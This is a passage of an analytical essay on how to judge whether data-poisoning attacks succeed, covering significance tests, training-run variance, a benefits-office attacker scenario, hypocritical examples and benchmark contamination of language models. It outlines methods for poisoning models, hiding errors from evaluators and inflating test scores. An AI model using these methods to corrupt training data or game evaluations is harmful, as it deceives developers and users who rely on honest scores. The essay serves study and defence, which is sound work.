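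Suppose the clean model gets 157 of 200 images right and the poisoned one 148, which is close to the fall from 0.786 to 0.74. Then b, the number of images only the clean model gets right, is 9 more than c, the number only the poisoned model gets right. If b is 12 and c is 3, the split is one that 15 coin tosses would match or exceed in unevenness only 3.5% of the time, which is fair evidence that the attack worked. If b is 30 and c is 21, 51 tosses would split at least that unevenly about 26% of the time, so the fall could easily be chance. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so readers can't tell which one they have if a paper reports only 0.785 and 0.74.

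*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) turns this into a formula for the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect, with 80% power:

2.80 × √((b + c)/n²)

With 200 images, this is 5.4 percentage points if the models disagree on 15 of them and 10 points if they disagree on 51. It is about 11.5 points for two independent 200-image tests. In that paper's comparisons, a 3.0-point gain was more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the models disagreed less often.

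*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models from a public ranking. The paired test needed fewer questions than the usual unpaired formula, by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons fell short of the conventional standard of 5% false alarms and 80% power. In one of them, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 4.9% under one version of McNemar's test and 5.4% under another, so whether the difference was significant at the 5% level depended on the version.

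Kotawala also warns about an error in calculating sample size. Three of five common power calculators give a number that users may be tempted to scale down for pairing, which leaves them with about half the sample they need. In a worked example, they would use 515 questions instead of 1,028. An experimenter who plans a poisoning study this way would miss many attacks that worked.

### Training the model again

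McNemar's test compares two finished models, and a significant result means that those two differ. It doesn't show that the poison caused the difference, because two clean training runs can also produce different models.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much accuracy varies between training runs. He trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, so about one pair in twenty would differ by more than 0.4 points. If an experimenter trained one clean and one poisoned network, a fall of 0.3 points would be very little evidence that the poisoning reduced accuracy.

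Jordan then tested whether the high-scoring runs had produced better models. He split the test set in two and selected the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of their advantage was specific to the images used to select them. He estimates that the variance of the networks' true accuracy was about one-twentieth of the variance of their test scores, which puts the standard deviation of true accuracy at about 0.03 points.

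This affects the interval rule, because Farchi and colleagues want the interval to represent performance in use. For a network like Jordan's, a range based on test scores would be several times too wide to do that. An attack that lowered accuracy by 0.2 points could lie well outside the normal variation in true accuracy and still be undetectable when comparing one poisoned run with one clean run. If the poisoned runs vary as much as the clean ones, averaging about 36 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 points on the same test set.

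Some learners vary more than this. When Jordan trained the same network for 4 passes over the data instead of 64, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 0.56 points, and part of that variation came from real differences in quality between the trained networks.

The results of attacked runs also vary with which examples the attacker happens to poison, a source of variation that clean runs lack. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models, repeated some of its attacks with three random choices of data. It measured how often the model did what the attacker wanted, not overall accuracy. The median standard error across 48 combinations of model and attack was 5.1 points, and in one setting the average success rate was 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The clean model's variation alone would be a poor guide to how much such results might change if the attack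 were repeated.

### Counting the failed attempts

Researchers usually try an attack more than once while developing it. If each null attack has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent null attacks will pass. Under the ± 0.030 rule with two 200-image tests, the chance that at least one null attack will pass reaches 85% after only three attempts.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, each must meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, which requires a difference of 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. The clothing classifier would then need tests of about 30,700 images to detect a one-point difference, up from 12,900. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects somewhat more, because it applies the full correction only to the most significant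 result and relaxes the requirement step by step for the others. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is looser because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the attacks that pass, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

All of these need a full count of attempts, and some attacks make many attempts by design. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang give the attacker a copy of the test set. One of their attacks tries many candidate sets of poison and keeps the one that causes the most errors on that test set. The chosen set causes the most errors partly because it is harmful and partly by luck, much like the best of Jordan's seeds. Measuring the errors on a second test set, not used in the search, removes the luck. Koh and colleagues report that their attacks remain strong when the attacker doesn't know the test data.

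### When the margin hardly matters

Such precautions would not have changed the main results of Koh and colleagues' 2018 attacks, which are a good example of a large effect. The attacker adds 3% poisoned data, and the defender discards the most suspicious 5% of each class before training. When the model classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, error rose from 12% to 29%. The test set had 25,000 reviews, so the rise is about 48 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes a difference of five standard errors as beyond doubt. On the Enron collection of emails, spam-filter error rose from 3% to 24% on 1,035 test messages, which is about 15 standard errors. Both attacks would count as successes under any plausible choice of ε.

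Other datasets resist the same attacks. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the best attacks on undefended linear classifiers, again with 3% poison, and recorded the highest error that any of them achieved. These are their results for support vector machines:

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / poison range |
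|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

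The last two columns contain their explanation. A linear classifier gives each example a score, a weighted sum of its features, and chooses the class by whether the score is above or below a threshold. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class. The poison range is the distance between the highest and lowest scores a permitted poisoned example could have. If the classes are far apart with little spread, the attacker must move the threshold far to cause many mistakes. If the poison range is small, each poisoned example can move the threshold only slightly.

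Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage from even the best possible attack:

error after attack ≤ clean loss + poisoned share × penalty

The clean loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, measured on clean data, tends to be low when the classes are well separated. The penalty grows with the poison range. In the Enron data, the range is roughly a hundred times the separation, so the limit is very loose and a large attack is possible.

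Clean error is a poor substitute for these measures. After Suya and colleagues removed the borderline emails from the Enron data, the clean classifier made almost no mistakes, yet the attack raised its error by 33.1 points. The census classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time before any attack, and the attack barely increased its error. Suya and colleagues caution that their experiments establish only a correlation, and the proof covers only linear classifiers.

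Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective if the rise in error exceeds the share of poisoned data, here 3%. By this standard the attack on digits 1 and 7 failed, because the error rate rose by only 2.4 points, although it tripled from 1.2% to 3.6%. On the 2,163 test images that Koh and colleagues list for this pair of digits, the rise is about five standard errors, so the attack would clearly succeed under a tolerance based on sampling error. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that in security applications the ratio of new errors to old ones might matter more. They list the census dataset among those on which no attack is effective, although the error rate rose by 3.2 points for the support vector machine, slightly above the threshold. For logistic regression, another linear method, it rose by 2.5 points.

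### What recent papers report

Some papers still report small effects without confidence intervals. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* flipped the labels of randomly chosen Fashion-MNIST images, trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000, using a single random seed throughout. The accuracies below come from the paper, and the standard errors come from the usual formula for two independent tests.

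| Labels flipped | Linear support vector machine | Fall, in standard errors | Random forest | Fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.65% | – | 84.55% | – |
| 5% | 71.50% | 3.7 | 83.85% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 70.05% | 4.7 | 83.95% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 70.65% | 4.3 | 84.35% | 0.2 |

The support vector machine clearly lost accuracy. It did slightly better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, but the difference of 0.6 points is less than half a standard error. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.7 points, and it lost least under the heaviest attack. This pattern is consistent with noise, though a small real effect is also possible. A paired test would be more sensitive, since all the models were tested on the same images. The largest drop amounts to 14 images, which would be significant at the 5% level only if the clean and poisoned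 forests disagreed on no more than about 50 of the 2,000. That number can't be worked out from the published accuracies.

For some attacks, the choice of which model to test matters more than the interval. *BRFID* (2026) studies three organisations that jointly train a detector of network intrusions. Each contributes 100 decision trees, and one organisation flips up to 60% of its own labels. The combined detector's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, because the 200 trees from the honest organisations outvoted the other 100. When the malicious organisation's trees were tested alone, their accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. The attack failed against the joint detector, which the honest organisations rely on, and the large drop was in the attacker's own trees.

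*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) is an example of better reporting. It studies a system that looks up building regulations before answering, and the attacker tampers with those documents, not with training data. Accuracy under strict marking fell by 21.6 points. The share of confidently worded answers fell by 4.3 points, and a question-by-question comparison with and without the attack gives a 95% interval from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 1.4. Because this interval includes zero, the answers may have become no less confident, even though many more of them were wrong.

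### Measuring the noise floor

An experimenter can avoid much of this theory by running null attacks and measuring the results. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *JevAdvBench* for attacks on the inputs of trained models. Their main target, Jev, returns a decision, such as a choice from a list, instead of text. Because Jev can give different answers to identical requests, they sent the unaltered questions again and counted the wrong answers. They found 4 in 2,388 calls, or 0.17%, and compared every attack with this rate, which they call the noise floor. Overall, the attacks reversed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, and the weakest, which only changed the order of the options, reversed 2.4%.

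The noise floor is uncertain because it is based on only four errors. Hu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.43%, using Wilson's method, which suits rates near zero better than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. Even the top of that interval is far below 2.4%. The comparison also favours the null attacks, because a real attack had to produce at least two wrong answers in three calls, while a single wrong answer counted towards the noise floor.

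Poisoning researchers can use the same idea, but their null attacks take more computation. Jev stays the same from one call to the next, so repeating a request captures all the relevant noise. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so a null attack has to include a new training run, along with any random selection of data that the real attack involves. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) includes a run with no poison to measure how often its image classifier makes the attacker's preferred mistake without an attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) matches 32 poisoned training runs of language models with 32 clean ones. The attacker's chosen behaviour appeared at an average rate of 51% after poisoning and 0.25% without it. The runs cover different models and targets instead of exact repeats, because repeating every condition five times would have cost too much.

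Nineteen null attacks are enough to test whether an attack lowers accuracy, without a formula for the standard error. The experimenter runs the real attack once and ranks all 20 accuracy scores. If the poison has no effect, the attacked model is equally likely to take any place, so it has a one in twenty chance of coming last. This holds only if all 20 runs follow the same procedure, including how they draw their test images. A last place is evidence at the usual 5% level that the attack lowered accuracy, but the experimenter still has to judge whether the drop is large enough to matter.

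## A benefits office and attacks that raise accuracy

Farchi and colleagues object to their own interval rule. They note that a rise in accuracy is "probably good for the learner", so a definition that treats rises and falls alike is wrong.

Their own reward function makes the objection stronger. Suppose Q is 0.80, the tolerance ε is 0.02, and tampering raises accuracy to 0.83. The attacker's reward is

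R = 2Q − Q_A = 1.60 − 0.83 = 0.77

An attacker who leaves the data alone receives Q, which is 0.80. Tampering reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.03 to 0.77, which is outside the normal range of 0.78 to 0.82, so the attack counts as a success under the rule. As accuracy rises further, the attacker's payoff falls and the attack more clearly counts as a success. The game avoids this contradiction by assuming that corrupting a feature in use always lowers performance, but real tampering doesn't always do so.

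### Counting only falls

The obvious repair is a one-sided test, in which an attack succeeds only if

Q_A < Q − ε

This is the same as requiring R > Q + ε, so every successful attack now pays more than doing nothing.

The one-sided test also produces fewer false alarms. In the clothing example, with a tolerance of 0.030 and two separate tests of 200 images, about 46% of null attacks passed the two-sided rule. Half of those were rises, so about 23% pass the one-sided rule. To keep false alarms to 5%, the experimenter needs a tolerance of about 0.067 instead of 0.080. The experimenter has to choose the direction before seeing the result, because choosing it afterwards raises the false-alarm rate to that of the two-sided test.

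*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) already uses a rule like this, counting a poison as effective if adding it to clean data hurts test accuracy. When only 5% of the data was clean, a model trained on that part alone was about 75% accurate, and adding the poisoned 95% lowered accuracy by about 9%.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker definition of success, in which a poison works if adding it brings no significant improvement. This suits someone who alters their images so that a company scraping the web gains nothing from them. A model trained on a clean 10% of the CIFAR-10 images reached 82.30% accuracy, and one trained on a clean 80% reached 93.90%. If the company holds the 10% and adds poisoned images that leave accuracy at 82.30%, its accuracy hasn't fallen, but it is more than 11 points below the proper baseline,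 which is the accuracy it could have reached with unaltered images.

### An attacker who is paid per approval

The one-sided test assumes that the attacker wants the learner to do worse, but Farchi and colleagues describe an attacker who does not. A social security service trains a model on past cases to determine who is eligible for support. An intermediary office represents applicants and charges a fee only when they succeed. The office can earn more by tampering with the service's records so that the model approves more people. The model might learn, for example, that people with higher incomes are eligible.

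They give no figures for this case and don't discuss what happens to accuracy, so the numbers here are invented. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 are eligible. The service loses 5 units for each wrong approval and 1 for each wrong refusal.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible and approved | 280 | 360 |
| Eligible but refused | 120 | 40 |
| Ineligible but approved | 80 | 130 |
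| Ineligible and refused | 520 | 470 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Total approvals | 360 | 490 |
| Cost to the service | 520 | 690 |

Under the one-sided test, this attack fails at any tolerance because accuracy rose. But the intermediary would consider it a success. If it represents all the applicants and charges 100 dollars per approval, its income rose from 36,000 to 49,000 dollars. The attack also left the service worse off, raising its cost by a third.

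Under the two-sided test, the attack succeeds if the tolerance is 0.02 and fails if it is 0.03. If the result matches the intermediary's own judgment, that is luck. After a different attack, the model might approve 270 eligible applicants and 40 ineligible ones. Accuracy would again be 0.83, so the test result would be the same. But approvals would have fallen to 310, losing the intermediary 5,000 dollars, and the service's cost would have dropped to 330.

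A little algebra shows why accuracy is such a poor guide here. Let a be the number of extra eligible applicants whom the model approves after the attack, and b the number of extra ineligible ones. Then

change in accuracy = (a − b) / 1,000

change in approvals = a + b

change in cost = 5b − a

In the table, a is 80 and b is 50. All three quantities rise whenever a is larger than b but smaller than 5b. With 50 extra wrong approvals, that covers every value of a from 51 to 249, so the example doesn't depend on a being exactly 80.

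If a wrong approval costs c times as much as a wrong refusal, the attack harms the service only when c is above 1.6. Someone who thinks it much worse to leave an eligible person without support than to pay an ineligible one could reverse the weights, and the attack would then lower the cost from 680 to 330. The 80 eligible people who now receive support would presumably favour those weights. The intermediary earns the same under either weighting, so the attacker's success has to be judged separately from the harm to the service.

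### Rises that come from luck or better training

Accuracy can also rise by chance. If the service measured its accuracy on two separate samples of 1,000 applicants, the difference of 3 points would be only about 1.7 standard errors, and a null attack would produce a change at least that large about 8% of the time. The rise in approvals, from 36% to 49%, would be nearly six standard errors on the same samples. An investigator who looked only at accuracy might therefore attribute the change to chance, but one who also checked approvals would have almost no doubt that the system's behavior had changed.

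Tampering sometimes helps the learner. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on data with a weak useful signal and strong irrelevant noise. Ordinary training fits the training examples almost perfectly by memorising their noise, and under the paper's assumptions its error on new examples is at least 24%. Huang and colleagues prove that randomly flipping a small share of the labels at each training step keeps this memorisation below a fixed level while the network continues to learn the signal. The error on new examples then becomes very small if each example has enough dimensions relative to the number of examples. In their experiments on part of CIFAR-10, the advantage of flipping labels grew as they added more noise to the images.

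But the trainer redraws those flips at every step. An outsider who corrupts the dataset usually flips a label once, so the network trains on the same wrong label throughout, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Correcting mistakes is a more dependable way for an outsider to help. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) studies classifiers that label each new input by a vote among the most similar training examples, and looks for the examples most worth correcting. Many wrong labels never change the outcome of a vote, so fixing them is wasted effort. Correcting the few low-quality examples that do change outcomes raised accuracy significantly. An outsider who did this without permission would make the service's model more accurate, but the intrusion would still be a security breach.

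The same tampering can lower or raise accuracy, depending on how the learner trains. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several versions of CIFAR-10 that earlier attackers had designed to be useless for training. One version, called Unlearnable Examples, reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 94.23% to 22.72%. Under adversarial training, in which the learner trains on inputs altered to mislead it, the same tampered images raised accuracy from 82.17% to 83.67%.

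The rise is about 2.8 standard errors on the 10,000 test images, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain it. Differences between training runs might, but the paper gives no error bars for them. The network's accuracy on deliberately altered test images also rose, but only from 46.99% to 47.25%, which is well within chance. An attacker who wanted to ruin the network would have failed completely against this learner, and the one-sided test correctly counts this attack as a failure.

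### Higher accuracy that hides harm

Tao and colleagues then designed their own attack, which raises ordinary accuracy but seriously damages robustness, the accuracy that remains when someone makes tiny changes to the finished model's inputs. Learners use adversarial training to protect robustness, though it usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. The table gives the results for adversarially trained networks on four image collections, with robustness measured as accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks on the inputs.

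| Dataset | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, poisoned training | Robustness, clean training | Robustness, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% | 88.07% | 46.99% | 35.44% |
| SVHN | 93.95% | 96.06% | 50.50% | 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 24.30% | 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 18.54% | 12.53% |

The attack changes the training images to make them easier to classify. A simplified version of the paper's mathematical model shows how this can do harm. Each input has one strong feature, whose average is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features, whose averages are only +η and −η, where η is much smaller than 1. Together, the weak features help classify inputs that nobody has altered. But someone who can shift every feature of an input by 2η can move a weak feature's average from η to −η, so that it points to the wrong class.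 A learner trained against shifts of 2η on clean data therefore learns to ignore the weak features.

The poisoner hides the weak features' vulnerability by shifting every feature in the training data by 2η towards the correct class, which raises the weak features' average to 3η. Even when training includes shifts of 2η against the correct class, the weak features still average η in the right direction, so the model keeps relying on them. The test inputs are unchanged, so the weak features average only η there. They help the model do well on ordinary inputs, but it does badly on inputs that an attacker has shifted by 2η.

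Training against larger shifts can defend the learner. On CIFAR-10, increasing the permitted change in each pixel from 8/255 to 14/255 of the brightness scale brought robustness back to 48.63%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 80.00%. A provider who watched only ordinary accuracy would see an 8-point loss and might switch the defence off.

The one-sided test can handle this attack if Q measures the performance the learner cares about. If Q is robustness instead of ordinary accuracy, the CIFAR-10 attack lowers it by 11.55 points and clearly succeeds. A learner's use of adversarial training already shows that it cares about robustness. Ordinary training does not provide robustness, even on clean data, and under ordinary training the same poison lowered accuracy from 94.23% to 75.92%.

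No average adequately measures an attack's success when the harm falls on a few people. Suppose that tampering corrects 50 of the benefits service's decisions but makes it refuse 20 eligible single parents whom it previously approved. Accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.83. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), the poisoned network misclassifies a single target example and performs as well as before on the others. The poison even works like adversarial training, since it makes the network more robust against some altered inputs that it would otherwise assign to the target's class.

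### Higher scores without better models

So far the rises in accuracy have been real, because the model made fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs. An attacker can also raise a model's score without improving the model. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes a "false friend" who tampers with the data used to check a model before release. The false friend takes inputs that the model gets wrong and changes their pixels very slightly until the model gets them right. Tao and colleagues call these altered inputs hypocritical examples.

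A good CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy rose from 94.4% to 100% on such images. A classifier trained on data with 90% noisy labels also reached 100%, up from 9.8%, which is about what random guessing gives with ten classes. A small untrained network went from 8.56% to 99.56%. If a company required 99.9% accuracy before release, both trained classifiers would pass.

The measured score depends on how many mistakes the false friend can conceal:

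measured accuracy = 1 − true error × share of mistakes left visible

Adversarial training only slightly reduces that share of concealed mistakes. One adversarially trained network had a true accuracy of 84.08%, so it misclassified 15.92% of the images. On hypocritical examples its measured error was 3.08%, which means the false friend concealed about four in five of its mistakes.

Hypocritical examples are not data poisoning, because the false friend leaves the training data alone, but they can hide poisoning. One network in the paper, trained on poisoned images, was only 11.13% accurate on clean images but scored 100% on the hypocritical set. A network of the same design trained on clean data scores 94.38% on clean images. Anyone who compared only the 100% and the 94.38% would conclude that the poisoning had helped, when it had made the model far less accurate on clean images. The attack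 needs detailed knowledge of the model, and Tao and colleagues leave open how well it works without that.

Tampering with the training data alone can have a similar effect if the attacker knows the test questions. Researchers call this test-set contamination, and it often happens by accident because language models learn from web text that may include published tests. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The models' scores stayed close to the zero-copy score up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the maximum at about 100.

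When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the scores fell back to the baseline. The models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics they could use elsewhere. The largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the uncontaminated models solved almost none of the problems. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how contamination affects a model that already has some mathematical ability.

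Here too, whether one copy of the test counts as a dramatic success or a failure depends on the measure. Besides the score, Schaeffer and colleagues recorded the cross-entropy loss on the correct solutions. From models of several sizes, they estimated the lowest loss that training on clean text could ever approach. Nearly all the models whose training data included a single copy of the test had a loss below that limit, although their scores had barely moved.

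Larger models can also gain from contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a model with about 7 billion parameters. One received further training on 15,000 clean examples, the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six tests. The contaminated version averaged 53.27% on those tests, against 42.47% for the clean one. On two of the six, the contaminated version also beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

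Comparing a model with an identical one that never saw the test would show how much of its score is genuine. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs, but an ordinary developer has only the contaminated model. The paper proposes that developers deliberately add a few test questions to the training data at known rates. The developer can then use the model's behaviour on questions it has certainly memorised to estimate the probability that it has memorised each of the others. About ten examples were enough to calibrate simple methods.

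Dropping the memorised questions doesn't always correct the score. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model has memorised 150 of the hardest. Without contamination, it would have answered 30 of those 150 correctly, and it answers 210 of the other 350 correctly. Its true accuracy is 240 out of 500, or 48%, but its measured accuracy is 360 out of 500, or 72%. If the developer drops the memorised questions, the score is 210 out of 350, or 60%, which is still 12 points too high because the remaining questions are easier.

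Wei and colleagues therefore combine two estimates for each question: the probability m that the model has memorised it, and the probability g that an uncontaminated model would have got it right. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the question counts as

m × g + (1 − m) × y

If the developer in the example knew both probabilities exactly, the total would be 240 and the corrected accuracy would be 48%. In practice, methods for detecting memorised questions are nearly useless when the model has seen a question only once. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they ranked a memorised question above an unseen one between 53% and 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the model had seen 64 or more copies of a question, they ranked it correctly at least 99% of the time.

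The benefits service could run into a simpler version of this problem. It might hold back part of its historical records as a test set, but the intermediary may have tampered with those records too. Suppose they list all 130 wrongly approved applicants as eligible. The service would then count those approvals as correct and measure an accuracy of 0.96, when the true figure is 0.83.

### The same calculation for a teacher and an attacker

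The intermediary wants a particular model, and lower accuracy is not part of the plan. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, give a general formula for attackers of this sort. Let D₀ be the original data, D the altered data, and θ(D) the model that the learner fits to D. The attacker chooses D to minimise

risk(θ(D)) + effort(D, D₀)

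The risk measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, so it includes accuracy only if the attacker cares about accuracy. The effort measures how much the attacker had to change. The problem has two levels because, to choose a dataset, the attacker has to work out what the learner would do with each possible one.

Mei and Zhu took the formula from machine teaching, the study of how a teacher should design the best lesson when they know how the student learns. They describe "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker". Both choose data that will lead a learner to a particular model, but the attacker's poisoned dataset leads to a model that only the attacker benefits from, whereas a lesson leads to a good one.

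Their examples have goals as specific as the intermediary's. In one, the attacker alters measurements of 1,600 wines so that alcohol alone seems to determine quality. In another, the attacker makes a spam filter learn to ignore the word "credit". The most instructive example uses records of how many days a lake in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the records falls by 0.1 days per year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend, and succeeds if the slope becomes zero or positive.

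The easiest way to flatten the line depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best plan is to change nearly every year a little. Assuming a slope of exactly −0.1, the attacker removes 5 days of ice from 1900, adds 5 days to 2000, and changes the years between in proportion. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best plan is to change only the final year, by about 172 days. Both plans flatten the line, but any analyst who looked at the records would notice the second.

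Now suppose a clerk really had left 172 days out of the entry for 2000. A researcher who corrected the entry would change the data exactly as the attack did, and the learner would fit the same line. The correction differs from the attack only in whether the new entry is true and whether the person who changed it had permission.

### Whether a welcome change can be an attack

A defender of the one-sided test might reply that a change the learner welcomes is not an attack, and that the test is right to ignore rises in accuracy because nobody needs protection from improvements.

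The benefits service might well welcome an accuracy of 0.83 if that were all it knew, but not once it learned that its costs had risen by a third. So the reply works only if the learner welcomes the result knowing about the costs. The reply then no longer supports the one-sided test, because the service can't judge the result from accuracy alone.

An unauthorized change can be a problem even when the service knows all the facts and welcomes the result. A volunteer might break into the service's records and correct only genuine mistakes, raising its accuracy and lowering its costs. The service would still want to know who had been in its records and how, because someone with that access could make harmful changes later. The volunteer has also influenced decisions about public money without permission, however good those decisions are.

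This suggests treating any unauthorised influence on the model as an attack, whatever its effect on accuracy. Authorisation separates cases that look alike in the data. Huang and colleagues' random label flips are a training method when the learner makes them and sabotage when an outsider does. Permission therefore determines whether someone attacked the system, but the attack's success depends on what the attacker wanted. If any unauthorised influence counted as success, an attacker who meant to ruin a model and slightly improved it would have succeeded.

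The learner's permission doesn't settle every case either. One developer may add test questions to its own training data to inflate a score, while another adds a few to measure contamination, as Wei and colleagues propose. Both have authorised the change, but the first misleads customers who choose a model by its score and who gave no permission.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning without reference to accuracy, as manipulation intended to make the trained model "mispredict in a way that the attacker can then exploit". This definition covers the intermediary's 50 extra wrong approvals, which the one-sided test misses. But it doesn't cover the 80 extra correct approvals, which also earn the intermediary a fee each and account for more than 60% of its additional income.

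## Removing training examples to change one prediction

The intermediary in the benefits case has no stake in the model's accuracy. The contractor who wants a rival's bid in the spam folder does have one. Accuracy should stay where it was, because a mail provider that notices a drop may look for the cause. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, make this part of their definition of success. Their attacker can't add or alter anything. It can only delete up to k training examples, and it wants the learner to give one target example a particular wrong label. The attack succeeds if

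1. the learner, trained on what remains, consistently misclassifies the target, and
2. |accuracy without the attack − accuracy with it| < α.

The attacker deletes training examples that would have led the learner to predict the target's label correctly. The simplest version removes the k examples most similar to the target but keeps any that already have the label the attacker wants.

### The normal range as a condition of success

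The second condition reverses the earlier interval rule of Farchi and colleagues, although all three also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The earlier rule counts an attack as a failure if performance stays within its normal range, Q ± ε, whereas the second condition requires performance to stay within a range set by α. If α is no larger than ε, no attack can satisfy both definitions. With ε at 0.03 and α at 0.05, an attack that changes the target's label and lowers accuracy by four percentage points would satisfy both.

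The earlier rule suits a saboteur, who wants accuracy to fall, but even a perfect attack on a single message would fail under it. The later rule suits the contractor, who wants the one wrong answer and no other change.

If the second condition is meant to avoid notice, ε is a natural choice for α, since a shift within the normal range wouldn't stand out.

Barash and colleagues acknowledge, though, that someone who knows the size of the dataset may detect the omission. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the attacker deleted 20 of 400 images. A provider that counted its records would notice that 5% were missing, even if accuracy hadn't changed.

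### What 50 trials can show

Barash and colleagues tested the attack on two-class synthetic datasets of 400 points each and on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They averaged the results over 50 trials for each combination of attack and learner. These are their leading results for an attacker who knows the learner, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method assuming 50 trials.

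| Data | Learner | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Synthetic | Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Synthetic | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.76–0.94 |
| Synthetic | Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.75–0.94 |
| Synthetic | Decision tree | 0.85 | 0.73–0.92 |
| Synthetic | Naive Bayes | 0.58 | 0.44–0.71 |

With 50 trials, the standard error of a rate near one half is about 7 percentage points. That is too few trials to rank the learners with rates from 0.85 to 0.88, but naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was clearly harder to attack on the synthetic data. On the digits, every attack on naive Bayes succeeded.

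Some of the published rates are impossible with the stated 50 trials. A rate of 0.99 would require 49.5 successes, and 0.85 and 0.87 would also require fractional numbers of successes. Those rows may be based on a different number of trials, which would change their intervals.

On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a neural network that was 80% accurate. An attacker who didn't know the exact learner usually did much worse. On the digits and synthetic data, such an attacker's best results ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

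Success also depended on the digit shown and the digit the attacker wanted the learner to predict instead. Barash and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, and the success rate against a support vector machine was 0.82. Even if every pair were equally easy, the 90 rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence that some pairs are easier than others.

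These rates also don't measure whether the model misclassifies the target "consistently". In the digit experiment, each trial retrains the model once and records whether it misclassifies the target. One run is enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which always gives the same answer with the same training data. But a randomly initialised neural network might misclassify the target in one run and get it right in the next.

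### Whether accuracy really stayed the same

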